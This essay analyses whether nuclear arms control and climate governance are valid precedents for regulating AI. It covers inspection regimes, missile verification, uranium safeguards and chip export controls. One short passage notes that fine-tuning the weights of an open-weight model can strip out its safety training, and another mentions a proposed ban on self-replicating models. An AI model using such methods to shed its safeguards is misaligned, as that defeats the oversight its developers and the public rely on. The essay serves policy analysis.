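# Where nuclear weapons and climate change fail as precedents for AI, a general-purpose technology

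## What the comparisons claim and what a general-purpose technology is

Researchers, company heads and diplomats often explain artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with something the world has already had to govern. Two comparisons recur in the debate about AI's gravest risks: nuclear weapons and climate change. People who draw the nuclear comparison tend to propose international inspection, and those who draw the climate comparison tend to propose an international scientific panel. A common objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning that most of the economy can use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the fields that adopt it. How much this objection weakens the case for a policy depends on the policy and on why it worked the first time.

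The best-known nuclear comparison is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published on 30 May 2023, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* calls on the world to take the danger of human extinction from AI as seriously as other threats to whole societies, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement does not mention climate change, although the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed it. It compares how much attention the dangers deserve and proposes no policy.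 Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, went further in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, arguing that the world had cooperated successfully against nuclear war and should make the same effort against the danger from AI.

Eight days earlier, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had written that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful future systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), created in 1957 according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, sets safety standards for nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Its AI counterpart would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or of compute,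 the processing power that trains and runs AI models. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, and they hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this practical. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would continue without licences or audits, because the risks of the systems of 2023 seemed to them comparable to those of other internet technologies. The post therefore used nuclear energy as the precedent for future systems and the internet as the precedent for existing ones.

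Altman repeated the idea in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In May, his colleague Chris Lehane suggested a global body that might include China, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported. By July, Altman wanted a US-led forum that would give countries and companies access to the technology if they followed its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). In September, Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for UN Secretary-General, called for governments to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, in an interview published in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026).

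Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is less keen on global control of AI. In an interview for RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he doubted that anyone could take in what is happening in Russia, China and the United States at once and claim to be governing it. He preferred a few common criteria and some minimum guarantees from the leading companies. But he too drew on a nuclear precedent, offering as his model the way his agency works with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company.

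The climate comparison has a similar history. *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (Milmo, 2023), in The Guardian, reported that Hassabis suggested oversight could begin with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). This was in October 2023, shortly before a British summit on AI safety. The IPCC is a United Nations body in which scientists assess published climate research for governments, and it has no regulatory role. Hassabis also said that countries had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and must not repeat the delay with AI, according to DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023). Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had already asked for an IPCC-like body, according to International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes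 AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI.

By the summer of 2026, the three company heads who had signed the 2023 sentence were each recommending a different institution as a precedent for AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their proposals. Amodei wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, with power from the first day to block a model's release. Altman still favoured the IAEA. Hassabis now favoured a version of FINRA, the body through which the American securities industry polices itself under government supervision. His version would begin with voluntary tests up to 30 days before release and might later make passing them a condition of sale in the United States, as he told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). All three share a view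 of how grave the danger is and favour outside testing before release.

### The three criteria

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term "general-purpose technology" its usual definition in 1995. The technology must be used across a large share of the economy's sectors, and it must keep improving, so that users get more from it at lower cost. It must also give rise to complementary invention, which means that advances in the technology raise the return on research in the industries that use it, and those industries' inventions increase demand for further advances. This third criterion is the hardest to meet. Ballpoint pens fail it because, although every office uses them, better pens have not led offices to reorganise their work.

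| Technology | Pervasive use | Continued improvement | Complementary invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Mines at first; later mills, railways and ships | More than a century of gains in power and fuel economy | Locomotives, steamships, mechanised factories |
| Electricity | Nearly every home and workplace | Cheaper generation, longer transmission lines | Motors, lighting, refrigeration, broadcasting |
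| Computing | Nearly every sector | Decades of falling cost per calculation | Software, the internet, smartphones |
| Nuclear fission | Weapons, power stations, some ships, medicine | Real, but uneven | Little outside the nuclear industry itself |
| AI | Already wide, above all in work with text and code | Fast | Under way, with much of it still to come |

Fission is a borderline case. A nuclear reactor supplies the same electricity as a coal plant, and the motors and refrigerators that followed depend on electricity, whatever its source. Fission therefore feeds a general-purpose technology without clearly being one. Economists disagree about how to classify it. Vernon Ruttan counted nuclear power among six general-purpose technologies with military roots in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006). Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar left it out of *Economic Transformations*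 (2005), though their list has 24 entries and runs from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. The criteria leave room for this kind of dispute because nobody has fixed how many sectors must use a technology for it to count as pervasive, or how long it must keep improving. The answer can also depend on when the judgement is made. In 1750, steam engines did little except pump water out of mines, so an observer would have had good reason to leave steam off the list.

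The case that AI is widely used and keeps improving is strong. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, describes it reshaping accounting, law, education, translation, advertising and software engineering, and treats it as a successor to steam, electricity and computing. The evidence of complementary invention is more recent. Makrehchi points to new kinds of business, such as research platforms and firms that evaluate AI systems for safety, but firms and industries usually need years to reorganize around a new technology. AI could also be seen as only the latest product of computing, which is one of Makrehchi's three readings. The choice between these readings matters little for policy, because either way a very large number of people use the same technology for very different purposes.

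Makrehchi's other two readings liken AI to nuclear technology for its risks and to the Industrial Revolution for its economic effects. He can consistently hold all three because a technology can be as widely useful as electricity and still carry a small chance of catastrophe. Many critics of the nuclear comparison nevertheless treat breadth of use as a decisive objection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews works in which they argue that nuclear weapons belong to a narrow class of military technology, while AI has applications across the economy and society. This difference is real, but whether it is enough to reject a given policy proposal depends on how the proposal draws on the past.

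### How an argument from precedent works

A precedent is a past case from which someone draws a lesson for AI. Where the lesson is a policy, the reasoning has four steps, though speakers seldom spell out more than the first and the last:

1. The policy succeeded in the past case.
2. It succeeded because of some fact about that case, the enabling condition.
3. The same fact holds for AI.
4. So the policy should succeed for AI too.

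Identifying the enabling condition is the hardest part, and both advocates and critics of a comparison tend to skip it. Critics point to a difference between the precedent and AI and conclude that the lesson doesn't apply. But any two technologies differ in countless ways, and a difference invalidates a lesson only if it removes the enabling condition.

Inspectors can watch for a nuclear weapons programme without ever seeing a weapon, because nobody can build a bomb without a scarce physical material that inspectors can find and measure. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a state obtains by running uranium through centrifuges or by reprocessing spent reactor fuel (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). Inspectors measure the material at the plants that handle it, compare the result with the operator's records, and investigate any that is missing.

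Private companies build AI, whereas governments built the bomb. That difference may matter a great deal for other lessons, but it does not by itself defeat the case for inspecting an input, since inspectors can weigh uranium in a private plant as well as in a state one. The ease of copying a trained model matters more here because it affects the condition that makes inspection work. A trained model consists of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre learn something about who can train a large model, but next to nothing about who has already copied one. The lesson from uranium may therefore hold for training, if chips turn out to be nearly as easy to track as uranium, but it does not extend to copies.

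The example also suggests why long lists of similarities and differences settle so little. Klyman and Piliero list ten features that nuclear weapons and AI share and ten that only AI has, and judge the differences more significant. Yet one of the differences, that AI can resemble human intelligence, does not affect whether an inspector can count chips. One of the similarities, that both technologies led to arms races, does not help the inspector either, and may well prevent her from getting access.

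The test requires a judgement about which condition enabled the earlier policy to succeed, and careful historians may disagree about it. Hatz relays two warnings from scholars who have studied the early nuclear years. Toby Ord observes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, so nobody can rerun the Cold War without inspectors to see what difference they made. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe add that the nuclear age is a sample of one. If AI lacks the enabling condition, the precedent no longer gives any reason to expect success, but the policy might still work for some other reason, which its advocates would have to supply.

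The same test applies to comparisons with past failures. The climate precedent supports Hassabis's warning about delay only if whatever made delay harmful for the climate is also true of AI. The test doesn't apply to every comparison, because people draw some only for vocabulary or a wider range of ideas, not to support a policy. Hatz argues that these comparisons can remain useful despite large differences between the two cases.

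### What "nuclear" and "climate" refer to

The test needs a definite past case, and "nuclear" can mean at least four: the bomb, the power plant, the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, or the treaty regime, with the IAEA as its inspectorate. Altman drew on the power plant when he proposed an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that oversees American reactors. Klyman and Piliero take a lesson about sharing safety devices with a rival from the arms race, when American officials gave the Soviets technology for locking warheads with codes.

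These lead to very different policies. In the interview where A-Baki asked for AI to be regulated on the model of nuclear weapons, she also said that humanity should give up nuclear weapons, but she did not ask it to give up AI.

The phrase "an IAEA for AI" blurs the difference between nuclear weapons and the treaty regime. IAEA inspectors work mainly on civil nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, and leaves their arsenals outside the agency's inspections. Washington and Moscow did open missile sites to each other's inspectors, but under treaties between the two of them. An agency that inspected the most capable AI projects would have to start with the United States and China, which control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute by Klyman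 and Piliero's figure. It would need a kind of access that neither government has granted the IAEA. Advocates may still be right to want such an agency, but the IAEA's record with states without nuclear weapons is weak evidence that they could get one.

"Climate" is ambiguous in a different way, because climate change is a by-product of energy use rather than a technology. It is therefore in large part a by-product of earlier general-purpose technologies such as steam and electricity. The word may refer to the physical problem, in which gases from burning fuel collect in the atmosphere and warm the planet, or to the politics around it, including the shared scientific assessments, the negotiations among nearly two hundred governments and the decades of delay. Hassabis took both his proposal and his warning from the politics. The fact that AI does not build up in the atmosphere is therefore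 an objection to his comparison only if that buildup made the panel useful or the delay harmful. It seems doubtful that it made the panel useful, but it quite likely made the delay harmful, since much of the carbon dioxide emitted in each lost year stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Anyone who repeats the warning about AI therefore has to explain what would make delay harmful in a similar way.

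## A weapon with one use and a technology with many

The bomb is the easiest nuclear technology to write a rule about because it is an object. South Africa had built six bombs by 1989. Its government then dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and later opened its records so that the IAEA could check that none was missing. Officials knew how many bombs there were and where, so they could destroy them all and prove it. South Africans lost nothing they used in daily life, and the nuclear power station near Cape Town kept supplying electricity.

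None of this works for an AI model. Weights are easy to copy, and once someone has published or stolen them, nobody can say how many copies exist or where they are. Deleting one copy therefore doesn't show that the rest are gone. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a study of how civilian and military uses of AI overlap, points out that the files are small enough to move without easy detection. A ban would also block useful work, because the same weights that find security flaws in programs can write a bank's software and tutor a schoolchild in algebra. Even finding flaws has a legitimate use, since the model does much the same work for a company repairing its own program as for an intruder breaking into it.

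Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which is a little like banning one use and keeping the others. But anyone who has the weights can change the model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Hickey notes that this costs far less than the original training, and that users of open-weight models can undo the safety measures. An inspector who approved such a model would know little about versions modified later.

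### Scope and strategic value

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) base their case against the nuclear comparison on AI's many uses. Michael Horowitz is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn is an analyst at Georgetown University. The magazine AI Frontiers published their essay on 27 June 2025. They also argue that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, but their points about scope and strategic value do not depend on that claim.

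They grant that splitting the atom is not inherently a weapons technology. But weapons are its most important use in world politics, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They expect most uses of AI to be commercial, and many military uses, such as software that helps officers make decisions, to involve no weapon. They would therefore look to bodies that set standards for technology that is already widespread, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Afina and Lewis (2023) reached a similar view two years earlier in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, calling AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons" because its makers increasingly design it for mass use.

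AI's many uses are a very strong argument against any policy that asks countries to go without it. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised never to own a bomb, at almost no cost to their economies. To make a similar promise about AI, they would have to give up a large part of their future growth. The argument is much weaker against a policy that lets countries keep the technology but asks them to admit inspectors, as the treaty does with civilian reactors.

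Horowitz and Kahn hold that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms its strategic position. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on the Iranian sites at Natanz and Fordow, which took place the month they wrote. Those governments went to war over a first bomb, but nobody would do so over a first machine gun or power station, because the value of those technologies depends on how good they are and how widely people use them. Horowitz and Kahn group AI with these technologies. Economic history supports them on past technologies. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person while Russia's rose by 7 per cent, according to Paul Scharre in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (CNAS, 2021). Russia had access to steam engines but fell behind because it industrialised late.

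Non-proliferation is much easier to run because it has a threshold, which a state crosses when it acquires nuclear weapons. Nine states have them, a tenth would be a visible failure, and governments can agree on what they are trying to prevent. An agreement about AI would have to set its threshold at some level of performance, and ordinary systems would soon reach whatever level the negotiators picked.

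A country gains a great deal from its first nuclear weapon, but it also gains from having more. After their first bombs, the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands more, which would make no sense if only the first one counted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty tries to stop more countries from getting a first bomb, while the two superpowers negotiated over numbers and types of missile in their own treaties. AI's value rises by degrees, which is a good reason not to copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a much weaker reason to ignore the treaties between the superpowers.

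Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might bring the threshold back by giving its creator a lasting advantage. In mid-2025 they called the concept "ambiguous and unproven" and added that AI short of superintelligence is valuable anyway, but progress since then has made the possibility harder to dismiss. The threshold they describe would still differ from the nuclear one. A bomb protects its ninth owner about as well as its first. The American monopoly lasted only four years, and the Soviet test of 1949 ended much of the advantage. If the first superintelligence gave its owner a permanent lead, coming second would be worth little. The danger would then lie in who built it first, while non-proliferation limits how many owners there are. Some of the deterrence proposals that Hatz reviews start from this worry.

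Very advanced AI might instead give many actors destructive abilities. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with the research organisation RAND, raises both this possibility and the possibility that such AI would upset the nuclear balance itself. If destructive abilities do spread this way, every additional owner matters again, and the non-proliferation precedent becomes more relevant than Horowitz and Kahn allow.

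### Civilian and military fission

A finished nuclear bomb has one use, but the technology used to make it also has civilian uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a weapons programme can look like a peaceful one until the last stage. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) quotes an American official who complained in 1955 that many countries would soon produce material "equally useful for peaceful or military purposes". Anyone who rejects the nuclear precedent because AI has civilian uses therefore has to explain how the treaty regime coped with a technology that had them too.

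The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer an explanation. They rate a technology on distinguishability (how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use) and integration (how widely armed forces and the economy use it). Low distinguishability means an agreement needs close inspection. High integration makes close inspection dangerous, because inspectors will see a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, splitting some into periods. The examples below show how the two ratings combine.

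| Technology | Military and civilian uses | Spread | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, from 1970 | Easy to tell apart | Niche | Limits on missiles, at first without inspections |
| Warships | Easy to tell apart | Wide | Limits in 1922 and 1930, which each navy checked with its own intelligence |
| Nuclear technology | Hard to tell apart | Niche | A ban on new weapon states, with intrusive inspections |
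| Space technology, from 1970 | Hard to tell apart | Wide | No new limits on weapons, despite three rounds of talks |

States could tolerate nuclear inspections because nuclear plants are largely separate from a country's other industries and weapons. An inspector in an enrichment plant learns about the nuclear programme but almost nothing about the country's tanks or car factories. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors as industrial spies, but they feared only the loss of nuclear technology.

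Space technology lacked that isolation, which made it harder to limit by treaty. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans refused, and struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites in general.

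Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the same position, which they call the "dead zone". They expect military and civilian systems to look alike, and an inspector who sees enough of a model to tell which kind it is will also learn about the companies and armed forces that rely on it. War on the Rocks, a security policy outlet, makes the same point about a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Each country might have to expose something valuable to reassure the other, and limiting that exposure would leave more doubt.

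They are more confident of this than the evidence warrants. Only five technologies fell in the dead zone, and one was the motor vehicle, for which they record no attempt at an agreement. They also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, reasoning that states have little to gain from limiting them. Yet they describe AI as an enabling technology of this kind, so their forecast applies a pattern found among weapons to a different kind of technology. Military and civilian versions of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, partly because the Soviets used the same boosters for bombs and spacecraft. A few years later the military rockets were in underground silos, the civilian ones had grown larger, and American analysts could distinguish them.

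Even so, their account identifies the right difference. Inspection worked for fission, despite its civilian uses, because few other activities depended on it, whereas so many depend on AI that inspection is harder.

### Telling permitted from forbidden

Hickey, who wrote his study while at OpenAI, applies the idea of distinguishability to AI. His historical case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. It banned their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, according to *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control*, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Hickey argues that the treaty was possible because both sides thought these missiles were destabilising and were confident they could recognise them.

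Banned missiles could be hard to tell apart from permitted ones. A factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railway wagons, but the SS-25 had a third stage and its second stage was 20 centimetres longer. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators agreed that up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the plant and watch its gates day and night, though they could not go in. The inspectors could weigh, measure and scan any wagon big enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened to look inside. Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant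 in Utah.

The arrangement survived disputes about the equipment. In early 1990, according to FAS, Soviet officials objected to the handling of the X-ray scanner's tapes and to its safety procedures, and delegations flew in from both capitals to discuss it. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, an accusation Russia denied.

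Votkinsk is good evidence that bitter rivals can agree on a way to tell very similar objects apart. But missiles can be told apart by length, which their owners cannot change overnight. The inspectors also had an easier job than the comparison with AI implies, because they were distinguishing the SS-25 from another nuclear missile and no civilian industry depended on the answer. The treaty therefore offers little evidence about whether anyone could separate a military AI model from a civilian one.

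Hickey's ratings suggest that this would be hard for most of what goes into AI. He rates distinguishability as low for training data and very low for algorithms. He rates computing power slightly higher, because a large training run uses conspicuous amounts of electricity and cooling. These reveal that someone is training a model, but not what the model is for. He gives software a medium rating and only military hardware a high one.

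Hickey therefore thinks it is more practical to limit weapons than models. A missile battery is visible and has a narrow purpose, so outsiders can judge what it is able to do. He gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system, which Vladimir Putin was willing to see deployed in 2009 because it would have done little against Russian missiles. A more general system would be less reassuring, since nobody could be sure what else it might do. Hickey acknowledges that an inspector could count drones but would struggle to confirm which model is flying them, because their owner can easily change the software. Such a treaty would therefore limit how many armed machines a country has, but not the AI they use.

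Some military AI may become distinguishable from civilian AI without a treaty. Drones have little room for chips and need answers faster than a distant data centre can provide them, so they tend to run different models from office assistants. Military planning and weapons research don't have these constraints, and Hickey expects scientific and engineering models in particular to look much the same in military and civilian use.

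### Narrow dangers inside a general model

Almost everybody would gladly give up a few of a model's thousands of possible uses. The clearest case is help with making biological weapons. States that consider giving up a weapon weigh its military value against its horror, according to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and biological weapons are horrific and have limited military value. A rule against such help would not affect banks, schoolchildren or most biologists.

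The United States has already tried to single out biology. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The approach suits specialised models better than general ones, which learn biology along with other subjects. For general models, Hickey suggests that developers could give vetted laboratories a fuller version and everyone else a restricted one.

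Horowitz and Kahn wrote in 2025 that it was still uncertain whether the danger was real. Even if it was, they wrote, AI would be one of several things that help countries acquire such weapons, like having more people with physics doctorates, which nobody regulates as weapons. The comparison is weak because a doctorate takes years and produces one expert, who has a conscience and a career to lose, while a model can advise a very large number of strangers at once.

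Banning a single capability means giving up little else, as it did with the bomb, but it doesn't help anyone count or locate copies of the model. Such a ban works best while the developer keeps the weights and can monitor users' requests. Hickey also wants states to agree on red lines, such as a ban on models that can replicate themselves, and to test one another's models for compliance. He admits that tests can miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

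### "Arms race" or "technology race"

In an arms race, one state builds weapons and its rivals respond by building their own. Commentators often describe the competition between the United States and China over AI as an arms race. Hatz, citing the legal scholar Matthijs Maas among others, reports that most scholars who have looked into it reject this description for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a particular weapon. Some prefer "technology race", a term Scharre also uses, for countries competing to adopt AI across their industries. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, adds that most of the competition is between businesses.

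Calling competition in AI an arms race affects what kind of agreement seems possible. Two countries in an arms race can agree on a ceiling, and both save money without becoming less safe. But a country that uses AI to run its hospitals and factories better is richer whether or not its rival does the same, so it loses something by stopping even if the rival stops too. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, argues that talk of an arms race also pushes other countries to choose between Washington and Beijing when they should be looking for their own place in the supply chain.

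A "technology race" can also be dangerous. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the fear between nuclear rivals with the competition to be first to a patent. In the model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner, and the danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched.

These scholars also do not deny that military AI could produce an arms race of the usual kind. Maas wrote about military AI to see what nuclear arms control could teach, and found useful lessons in how norms and networks of experts had slowed the spread of weapons. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) keeps the older label, "arms race", and discusses AI alongside the treaties, early-warning systems and export controls that followed the bomb.

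Scharre has since called the contest between the two countries an "adoption competition", and told Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast interview that AI accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget. Rivals cannot judge an army's strength in AI by its budget, as they could with missiles, which only governments buy, because an army can now benefit from research it never paid for. In the early days of the chip industry, Hickey recalls, Fairchild Semiconductor got up to 95 per cent of its revenue from the armed forces and the space agency, whereas today's AI developers earn theirs mainly from civilian customers.

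## Controlling the inputs: fissile material, chips and model weights

An outsider who cannot tell a dangerous AI model from a harmless one might still limit who builds large models by controlling the inputs needed to build them. The idea comes from nuclear policy. In 1946 the American government presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the world's fissionable raw materials. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, but later agreements also focused on materials. Some proposals for AI would control computer chips instead. Hatz describes one called "Chips for Peace", in which member countries would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and together deny essential inputs to countries that stayed out.

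Controlling an input works only if the input is excludable, meaning that those who have it can keep others from getting it. Fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, is a good example, though it is less excludable than its reputation suggests.

### From ore to alarm

Uranium ore is easy to obtain, since many countries mine it. Mills turn the ore into a powder called yellowcake. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and power stations typically need about 4 per cent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards. At 20 per cent uranium-235, the uranium counts as highly enriched, and bomb-makers usually want about 90 per cent. The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms inside reactors. Reprocessing plants separate it from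 the spent fuel.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) calls getting fissile material the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and designing and assembling the bomb relatively simple. The IAEA therefore checks the stocks each state declares. Inspectors weigh and count the material, measure its radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras.

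Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of a state making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses during processing. It also gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components |
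|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

In ordinary reactor fuel, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 is spread through nearly two tonnes of uranium. The conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and finished every other part of the bomb. They matter because an alarm is useless if it comes after the weapon exists. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detecting a theft should roughly match the time needed for conversion. Separated plutonium therefore needs much more frequent checks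 than fresh reactor fuel.

A state that wants to cheat can take a significant quantity of fissile material at once, or remove a little at a time and hide the loss among measurement errors. It can replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection. If inspectors find a shortfall that the state cannot explain, the IAEA's board can report it to the United Nations Security Council, but what happens next depends on what governments are willing to do.

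The system failed badly in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme during the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites and had little authority to look anywhere else. After the programme was discovered, the IAEA began reforms in 1993, and in 1997 its members adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to many more places and lets them swab surfaces for stray particles. It took the agency until 1999 to conclude for the first time that all the nuclear material in a country under the new rules was in peaceful use.

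In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme. He later sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya through suppliers in several countries. His network traded for more than a decade before the United States and its partners stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in 2003. Libya had also bought drawings of a warhead, but it had no bomb when it gave up its programme that year because it had never got enough centrifuges working. Iran and North Korea had more engineers and got much further.

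Baker judges the inspectors fairly favourably. The secret programmes they missed were all discovered or ended before producing a weapon, and he found no known major failure of inspections under the Additional Protocol. That record excludes countries that refuse the protocol, and North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb.

The number of nuclear states has nevertheless stayed well below what officials once feared. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within ten years, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Four (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built them, while Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden did not. Inspections don't fully explain this, since Germany and Japan also had American protection. But fissile material is hard to make, which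 gave other countries time to persuade, threaten or reassure those that might have built weapons.

### Chips as centrifuges

Horowitz and Kahn argue that no AI input can be withheld from others as easily as fissile material, because knowledge can spread indefinitely while nuclear technology depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". They are right about knowledge but overstate the role of geology. Uranium is a fairly common metal, and the hard part is enriching it, which takes precise machinery and years of practice. Chips are similar, since silicon is abundant but very few companies can turn it into an advanced processor.

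In an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) compare AI training with uranium enrichment. They point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. A data centre is then like an enrichment plant, and the data is like uranium. Both processes are long and expensive, and outsiders can measure the quality of the equipment.

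The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear-related goods, which is an advantage for controlling them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, keeps a list of civilian goods that could help a weapons programme, and each item on it has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some steps in making advanced chips have only one manufacturer. TSMC in Taiwan dominates production and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, while the American company Nvidia dominates design. Controls on AI chips could also leave most electronics unrestricted. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022, and a tiny fraction of all chips.

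Tracking the chips after they leave the factory is harder. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, which helps border guards find them and inspectors identify them precisely. Chips emit no radiation, and in a shipping crate they look much like other electronics. Companies sell AI chips by the million, so a few thousand can go missing unnoticed. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's best chips into China despite American export controls.

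It is also hard to say how many missing chips should cause concern. Sastry and colleagues give figures for the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and for the H100, an Nvidia chip of that period. Based on these figures, the training run would have taken about 8,700 H100s three months. Half as many chips could do the same work in six months, whereas waiting twice as long does not turn four kilograms of plutonium into a significant quantity. Chip inspectors therefore have to track how long people use their chips as well as how many they have.

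Location also matters less for chips than for fissile material. Enriched uranium bought abroad has to be shipped, whereas a company can rent chips in another country, train a model on them and download the result. Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia chips this way. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

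The rule may hurt Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But the company has an obvious interest in how Washington sees the rule, and it may find other suppliers. Rented chips are also easier to control than smuggled ones in one respect. The data centre's owner knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, and can cut the customer off, whereas nobody can recall a smuggled chip.

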